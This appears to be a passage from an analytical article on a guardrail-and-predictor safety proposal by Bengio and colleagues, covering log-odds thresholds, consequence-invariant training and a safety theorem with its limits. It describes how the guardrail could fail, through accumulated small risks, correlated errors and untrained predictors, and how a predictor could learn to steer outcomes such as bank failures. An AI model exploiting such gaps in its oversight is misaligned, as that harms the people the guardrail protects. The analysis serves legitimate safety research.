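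The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a chosen harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It compares the two using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from one in a million to three in a million, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α.

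Small increases can add up. With α slightly above 0.1, 100 answers that each add 0.1 would raise the log-odds by 10, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers must separately establish that the total increase stays acceptable.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Suppose the predictor estimates the probability that a bank will fail. Publishing a high estimate could start a run on the bank and make the prediction come true. If developers rewarded predictions that came true after publication, they could end up training the predictor to cause bank failures.

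Consequence-invariant training rules out such rewards. The developers fix the data before training and never reward or select a version of the predictor based on the effects of releasing its answers. The predictor can still learn to estimate how likely the bank is to fail if a particular forecast is published, but training does not reward it for either outcome.

Under the formal definition, if possible futures can be swapped without changing the past or any prior probability, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart in exactly the same way. For example, published forecasts might influence whether a number moves up or down by one at each step. If up and down are otherwise symmetric, training can't favor a predictor that steers the number to +5 over one that steers it to −5.

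This doesn't protect against steering toward 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and also say the full requirement is difficult to verify from a system's behavior.

### What the safety theorem proves

Even without a reward for causing harm, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The theorem calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. It groups predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss, which here measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. At every step of training,

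probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at random initialization. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any band.

If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training raises that share by a factor of at most 1,000, then at most one in a million is dangerous in each band afterwards. The probability across all the bands is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed one in a million either. This averaging is the whole proof, so the theorem is only as informative as the values of its two factors:

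| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The probability is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given that C_bad exists |
| A finite C_bad exists | Assumed |
| C_bad is small | Argued, because training has no direct signal that favors dangerous predictors |
| R_shell is small | Argued, because causing the harm requires many coordinated errors |
| The ideal Bayesian predictor is consequence-invariant | Proved |
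| The ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

The theorem also doesn't cover harm from errors caused by too little data or computation, people who misuse accurate predictions, adversarial queries, or agents built on top of the predictor. It measures harm by the ideal Bayesian predictor's estimates, not by what would happen. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, for example, a predictor that approves its use can count as safe. In the error budget, all these risks add to the theorem's bound.

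### Are dangerous predictors rare at every loss level?

To illustrate why R_shell should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

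The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but this number is of little use unless they are. A single flaw, such as treating every reply in a sympathetic tone as safe, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had this flaw, the dangerous share would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument that dangerous predictors are rare can fail if harmful errors coincide with patterns common among predictors in the same band.

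The claim can fail completely for untrained predictors. Suppose the chatbot would harm its users if nothing stopped it, and the predictor outputs 50% for every question. The predicted probability of harm is then the same whether a reply is released or withheld, so the guardrail releases every reply for any α above zero. If most untrained predictors behave roughly like this, most of the predictors in their loss band are dangerous, R_shell is close to 1, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

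Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with answers near 50% should make dangerous errors less likely, because such errors require a very low estimate of harm. That would be true of a guardrail that blocks any reply with a high estimated probability of harm, but theirs depends only on the difference between two estimates. A more detailed version of their bound reduces the problem by weighting each loss band by the chance that training has reached it. Developers would then mainly need dangerous predictors to be rare in the low-loss bands that training is likely to reach.

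Rarity is also uncertain in those bands. A predictor may learn common subjects first and keep making errors about rare hazards, for which it has little data. Most of its remaining loss would then come from the questions that matter most for safety. The design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about harm, which helps but doesn't ensure the remaining errors are harmless.

Bengio and colleagues propose looking for counterexamples to the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones within each range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would support it only weakly. If developers trained 1,000 predictors independently and could recognize every dangerous one, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that the training process produces a dangerous predictor less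 than about 0.3% of the time.
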